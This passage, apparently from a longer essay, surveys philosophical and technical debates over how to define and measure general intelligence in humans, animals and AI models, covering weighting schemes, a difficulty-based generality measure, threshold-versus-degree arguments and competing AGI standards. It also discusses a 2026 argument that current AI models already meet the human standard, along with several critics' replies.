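Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a fuller argument against what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose we score a person, a well-run group she belongs to, and an AI model out of 100 on four kinds of task:

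| Task | Person | Group | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Translating | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Repairing a bicycle | 60 | 80 | 5 |
| Settling a quarrel between neighbours | 50 | 70 | 30 |

The group beats the person at everything, so it comes out ahead of her however much we care about each task. To rank the AI model, we have to choose weights. Let the first two tasks share a weight $w$ equally, and let the other two share the rest. The average scores are then

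$$\text{person: } 55 - 30w, \qquad \text{group: } 75 - 20w, \qquad \text{AI model: } 17.5 + 75w.$$

If $w$ is below about 36%, the AI model comes last. Between 36% and 61% it beats the person but not the group, and above 61% it beats both.

People can choose weights without noticing. With all four tasks counted equally, the group averages 65, the AI model 55 and the person 40. If we list translation from five languages as five separate tasks, the AI model's average rises to 72.5 and the group's falls to 62.5, so the AI model overtakes the group even though their abilities haven't changed.

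An average also mixes up how well someone does with how many things they can do. We could instead count the tasks that the person and the AI model can each do to some standard. With a pass mark of 20, the person passes all four tasks and the AI model passes three. With a pass mark of 70, the person passes none and the AI model passes two. So the person is more general by the low standard, and the AI model is more general by the high one.

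Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that one formula might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score. They still think some comparisons are possible. Chess programs and self-driving cars, for example, are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A single scale also loses less information when abilities are correlated, as people's test scores are.

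AI systems can have what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence", a combination of abilities that rarely go together in people. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions that might seem just as ridiculous to something immune to them, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake therefore shows a blind spot, but neither it nor a brilliant test result shows much about a system's other abilities.

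There could still be a difference in kind. Animals move in so many ways that there is no neutral scale of mobility, but some can fly and others can't. One of the many dimensions of intelligence might have a similar break.

### How evenly success falls off

Hernández-Orallo's measure separates capability from generality by looking at how difficult an agent's successes are. In 2021 he and several colleagues applied it to people, animals and AI systems. As before, $C$ is capability, and $m$ is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. They added a version of generality that runs from $-1$ to $1$:

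$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2m - C^2}{C\,(q - C)},$$

where $q$ is the difficulty of the hardest tasks in the test. Take a test that goes up to difficulty 20. Ann, who can do everything up to 10 and nothing harder, scores 1. Ben, who can do half the tasks at every level, scores 0. Somebody who could do *only* the tasks harder than 10 would have the same capability as both of them and would score $-1$.

| Test | Who took it | Result |
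|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | Average of 0.31, with 13% of people below 0 |
| Continuing a series of letters | 48 people and 12 simple programs | People averaged 0.45, and many of the programs were less general |
| Recognising distorted pictures | 1,472 people, 5 macaques and 6 neural networks | People were the most capable and the most general |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Mostly close to 0 |

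Two of the letter-series programs did very well overall but were less general than most people. Both looked for arithmetic patterns, so they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed other rules. In the picture test, people and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest items right, and none of the neural networks did. On another test the researchers discuss, however, machines were more general than humans. More capable agents were not usually less general, so there was little sign of a necessary trade-off between capability and generality.

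Each of these tests covers only one kind of task. The researchers also measured 419 programs that do nothing except sort iris flowers into three species, and these averaged 0.75, far above the people in the mazes. The measure therefore shows how steadily an agent succeeds until tasks get too hard for it, not how many kinds of task it can do. To compare people with rats or AI models overall, researchers would need a broad set of tests and a single scale of difficulty for mazes, smells and everything else. The researchers think such a scale may be possible, but nobody has produced one.

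### Yudkowsky on the continuum

Yudkowsky thinks people often draw the wrong conclusion from the fact that nobody is perfectly general. Take a hash function, which turns any text into a jumble of fixed length that nobody can practically turn back. If you hash a long random text, even a superintelligence may never recover it from the jumble, but a tiny program with the text stored inside can supply it at once. From examples like this, one might argue as follows:

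1. Small agents can solve some problems that far more powerful agents can't.
2. So there is no perfectly general intelligence, only a continuum of agents that can solve more and more problems.
3. So there is nothing remarkable in how much more humans can learn than chimpanzees, and no reason to expect a sharp jump in what AI can do.

Yudkowsky objects to the last step, which is what philosophers call the continuum fallacy. No exact number of hairs turns stubble into a beard, but it doesn't follow that bearded men are no different from clean-shaven ones.

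This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the continuum makes humans unremarkable, but it doesn't show that humans differ in kind, because a huge gap on a continuum is still a difference in degree. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies his book with Nate Soares, says that generality "admits of degrees" and that there is no mature formal theory of it. For example, Deep Blue could play only chess, while the methods behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games. Another page for the book, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, says that machine intelligence has thresholds, but only as a best guess.

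The first page also has an example of how a difference in kind might arise. Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town. A town with 50 places worth visiting has 1,225 pairs of places, so Alice could memorise routes for years, becoming slightly more general with each one, and still not be able to do what Beth can. Even if using a map differs in kind from memorising routes, there are still degrees of generality among people with maps, since Beth's might cover only half the town.

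How much a mind gains from a new ability of this sort depends on how much different tasks have in common. Yudkowsky notes that anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, while a program can play superhuman Go and be useless at everything else. He suspects that people underestimate how much most tasks share. An ancient Greek could see that ships and anvils are nothing alike, but not that sailing and hammering use some of the same parts of the brain. The failure of memory training to improve reasoning is evidence against such overlap among the skills people acquire. It is weaker evidence against a shared ability to *acquire* skills, which those studies didn't set out to test.

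### Ruthenis's threshold

Thane Ruthenis went further than Yudkowsky in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on LessWrong. Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, just as a machine is either Turing-complete or not.

In Ruthenis's view, human thought is universal in the same way, because people can represent anything that mathematics can describe. When something has too many parts to keep in mind, they group the parts into something simpler. For example, they think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy and a crowd of traders as a market. Limited memory makes some things harder to understand, but on this view it doesn't make anything impossible to understand in principle. Deutsch draws a very similar threshold between people and other animals.

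Ruthenis later explained in the comments that Turing-completeness isn't enough, and that a general mind also needs a way of planning that can use any new idea as soon as it forms. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. They could do this without first playing random games in their head, since they could see from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis thinks that other animals, by contrast, learn what a new thing is good for only by dealing with it.

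The threshold is supposed to be inside the mind, and crossing it may have no visible effects at first. Humans had brains of modern size for many thousands of years before they built cities. Ruthenis thinks an AI system could similarly have a weak general ability hidden by its many specialised skills, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it had crossed the threshold.

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Some systems with only a handful of rules reach it, and ordinary computers passed it decades ago. All the gains in computers' usefulness since then have come from more memory, better programs and more data. cfoster0 suggested that minds are similar. Many animals may already have a general way of learning, and humans may have pulled ahead because language and culture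 let them build up better ideas to apply it to.

Ruthenis replied that animals can't have language and culture without the general ability, so the two explanations are equivalent. This makes the claim hard to test. If a creature counts as having crossed the line exactly when it has language, the line adds nothing to what we already knew about language. Penn and colleagues' claim about relations between relations is easier to test, because an animal can pass or fail an experiment on it.

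Ruthenis argues that if general intelligence didn't exist, we would see octopuses carry out successful plans that we could never make sense of, and much of nature would permanently baffle us. Since people seem able to understand whatever they study, Ruthenis concludes that they are fully general. But this evidence has the same bias as the history of science, because we might not notice what we can't understand.

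Another commenter suggested removing everything about a scientific field from an AI model's training data and seeing whether the model could reinvent the field. Ruthenis had considered a similar test, in which the model would be given only knowledge from before a certain date and would have to make later discoveries itself. If the gap between the two is short, a model might succeed just by connecting ideas that people already had. If it is as long as from 1940 to 2020, most humans would fail too, although Ruthenis counts nearly all of them as generally intelligent. Ruthenis thought a suitable gap should exist between these extremes, but didn't know how to find it.

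### Would a steep rise look any different?

One commenter found it strange to give GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, a zero for general intelligence, and suggested a different comparison. Suppose that each idea a mind has leads, on average, to $r$ further ideas. One idea then leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

ideas, including itself, as long as $r$ is less than 1. This total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 5 when $r$ is 0.8 and 10 when $r$ is 0.9. When $r$ reaches 1, there is no limit. A smooth change in $r$ therefore produces a steep rise and then a true threshold, much as a nuclear chain reaction either dies out or keeps going.

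Whether anyone could see the threshold depends on how long they watched:

| Further ideas per idea ($r$) | Total after 50 rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 64 | about 2.1 million | No limit |

The minds just above and just below the line seem similar after 50 rounds but have almost nothing in common after 1,000. Researchers who tested both for an afternoon would therefore be right to report a difference in degree, and historians who compared their achievements after many generations would be right to report a difference in kind. Another commenter on Ruthenis's post took roughly this view, agreeing that universality is binary but expecting a mind to reach it through gradual improvement, without a sudden jump in ability.

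In this model, a group may also cross the threshold when none of its members would alone. Suppose each idea leads its owner to 0.6 further ideas, so that a person alone has 2.5 ideas in total and then gets stuck. If she tells other people each idea, and they come up with another 0.5 between them, $r$ rises to 1.1 and the ideas never run out. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $r$ for people or chimpanzees, but it fits the evidence that human culture is open-ended while any one person's inventions are few. Any difference in kind between humans and other animals might therefore be between groups rather than individuals.

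Looking inside the mind could in principle distinguish a threshold from a steep rise in degree sooner. If one new mechanism appeared at the point where abilities began to rise steeply, that would support a threshold like Ruthenis's, whereas small improvements in every part would support a steep rise in degree.

### Which human sets the standard

AI companies can't wait for this question to be settled, so they pick a standard. Most pick a human one, but they differ considerably in which human they mean. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term "artificial general intelligence" was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted.

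Shane Legg, who wrote the definition of universal intelligence with Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, now uses a much more modest definition for "minimal AGI": an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. A system below this bar would fail at things we expect of anybody, while many people would fail to meet a higher one. He uses "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds can do, including the work of great scientists and composers.

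Hendrycks and colleagues also use one person as their standard, but a more accomplished one, a well-educated adult. They divide that person's abilities into ten areas, such as reading and writing, mathematics, and long-term memory, and give each a tenth of the total score. The equal weights are a choice, like the weights in the example of the three profiles. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories, which would in effect be amnesia.

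Demis Hassabis holds that a generally intelligent system must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested asking whether an AI system that knew only what physicists knew early in the twentieth century could come up with general relativity. He sets the bar this high because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so he thinks a general system should be able to do whatever brains have done.

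| Standard | What a system has to match | Whose abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | One ordinary person |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of ability | One well-educated adult |
| Hassabis's AGI and Legg's full AGI | Everything human minds have been able to do | Humanity pooled |

No individual meets the last standard, since nobody has combined Einstein's physics with Mozart's music and Carlsen's chess. Yet Hassabis considers human brains general. Both can be true if Einstein's achievement shows what the brain's architecture can do, and other people fall short because they learned different things or had less time. But brains also differ from birth, and it's far from clear that anyone could have become Einstein. Under this standard, as with the 100% human score on ARC-AGI, the achievements of a few people count as those of humans in general.

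Even the standards based on one person can be harder to meet than they sound. Few people are typical at everything, just as few would reach the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Other definitions don't specify which humans they mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement, co-written by Legg, that describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which could mean most people or the best person at each task.

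These differences affect when someone will say that AGI has arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in 2026 that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment it did. The article also quotes independent researchers who objected that the model's record scores relied on heavy tuning of its instructions. A model could easily meet Legg's lower standard and fail Hassabis's, so people who call it AGI and people who disagree could both be right.

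### The argument from individual humans

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached the standard of an individual person. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

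1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. No human is free of errors or has mastered every field, so general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universality.
3. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, if they show real skill across many areas.
4. Current AI models show at least as much skill, across at least as many areas.
5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current AI models have it too.

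Chen and colleagues rank the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought that AI models had reached the first two tiers.

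They accept that generality has no exact boundary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but that people still recognise clear cases. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators clearly lack it.

The conclusion is conditional, so one can also run the argument backwards. Someone certain that AI models aren't generally intelligent could conclude that individual humans aren't either, which is close to Armstrong and Yampolskiy's view. Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside because it is too far from most of the debate about AI.

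Several philosophers replied on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin disputed the third step. A giant table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation could in principle pass any written test, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. When a person talks sensibly, we also know that they have a brain like ours and aren't reading out somebody else's answers. We don't have that evidence for a machine built to sound like people.

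No such table could exist. With 30 symbols, there are about $10^{1{,}477}$ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin says this doesn't matter, because his point is about what "intelligent" means. He is right that the same behaviour can have different causes. But a real system that does well on many new problems can't have stored all the answers, so it must use a method that needs less storage, and the table example doesn't show whether that method is intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of.

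Daniel Story objects to how Chen and colleagues define general intelligence. They base the definition on the tasks humans can do, but when critics point out that AI models have no bodies, they say that expecting physical skills is human-centred bias. If human tasks set the standard, it seems unfair to drop the ones machines can't do. Chen and colleagues could answer that they mean cognitive tasks, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his ability to move. But Hawking had a body and had learned to use it, and there is no neutral line between cognitive tasks and physical ones such as repairing a bicycle.

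A more serious problem is that AI models need vastly more examples than children do to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That reply works if general intelligence is the ability to do many tasks. If it is the ability to learn them, as Legg and Hutter, and Yudkowsky and Soares, hold, the one who took a year has shown more of it. The same reply would also help Hassabis's critics, since by that standard Carlsen's loss to a computer counts fully and his quick learning is irrelevant.

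In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good test results aren't evidence of flexibility. They describe an experiment in which people and AI models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident answers even when told the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that the models struggled with long tasks and that their mathematical successes mostly recombined known techniques. AI has since improved so much at long tasks and mathematics that these two points are now much weaker.

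They mainly demand reliable performance in new situations and skills that carry over between fields. People don't clearly meet these requirements. Students who can solve a logic puzzle about catching under-age drinkers fail the same puzzle when it uses letters and numbers, and most training improves only the skills people practised. To reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion and still count individual humans as general, one needs a requirement that ordinary people meet and AI models don't. Learning a new task from a few examples is a better candidate than reliability.

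Two readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) questioned the comparison between LLMs and humans. One said that AI models have memory, data and energy that no human has, and that a person with the same resources would do at least as well. The reader likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we had achieved flight. This objection matters if we want to know how efficient a mind is, but much less if we only want to know what it can do.

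When people ask whether an AI is intelligent, "an AI" could mean a single conversation, all the conversations a model is having at that moment, or every version a company has released. With people, the matching choice is between an individual and a group. That choice makes a large difference because people know different things, so a group can do far more than any one member. Copies of one AI model mostly have the same abilities, so although a thousand copies can work faster and have more chances to get lucky, they can do few kinds of task that one copy can't.
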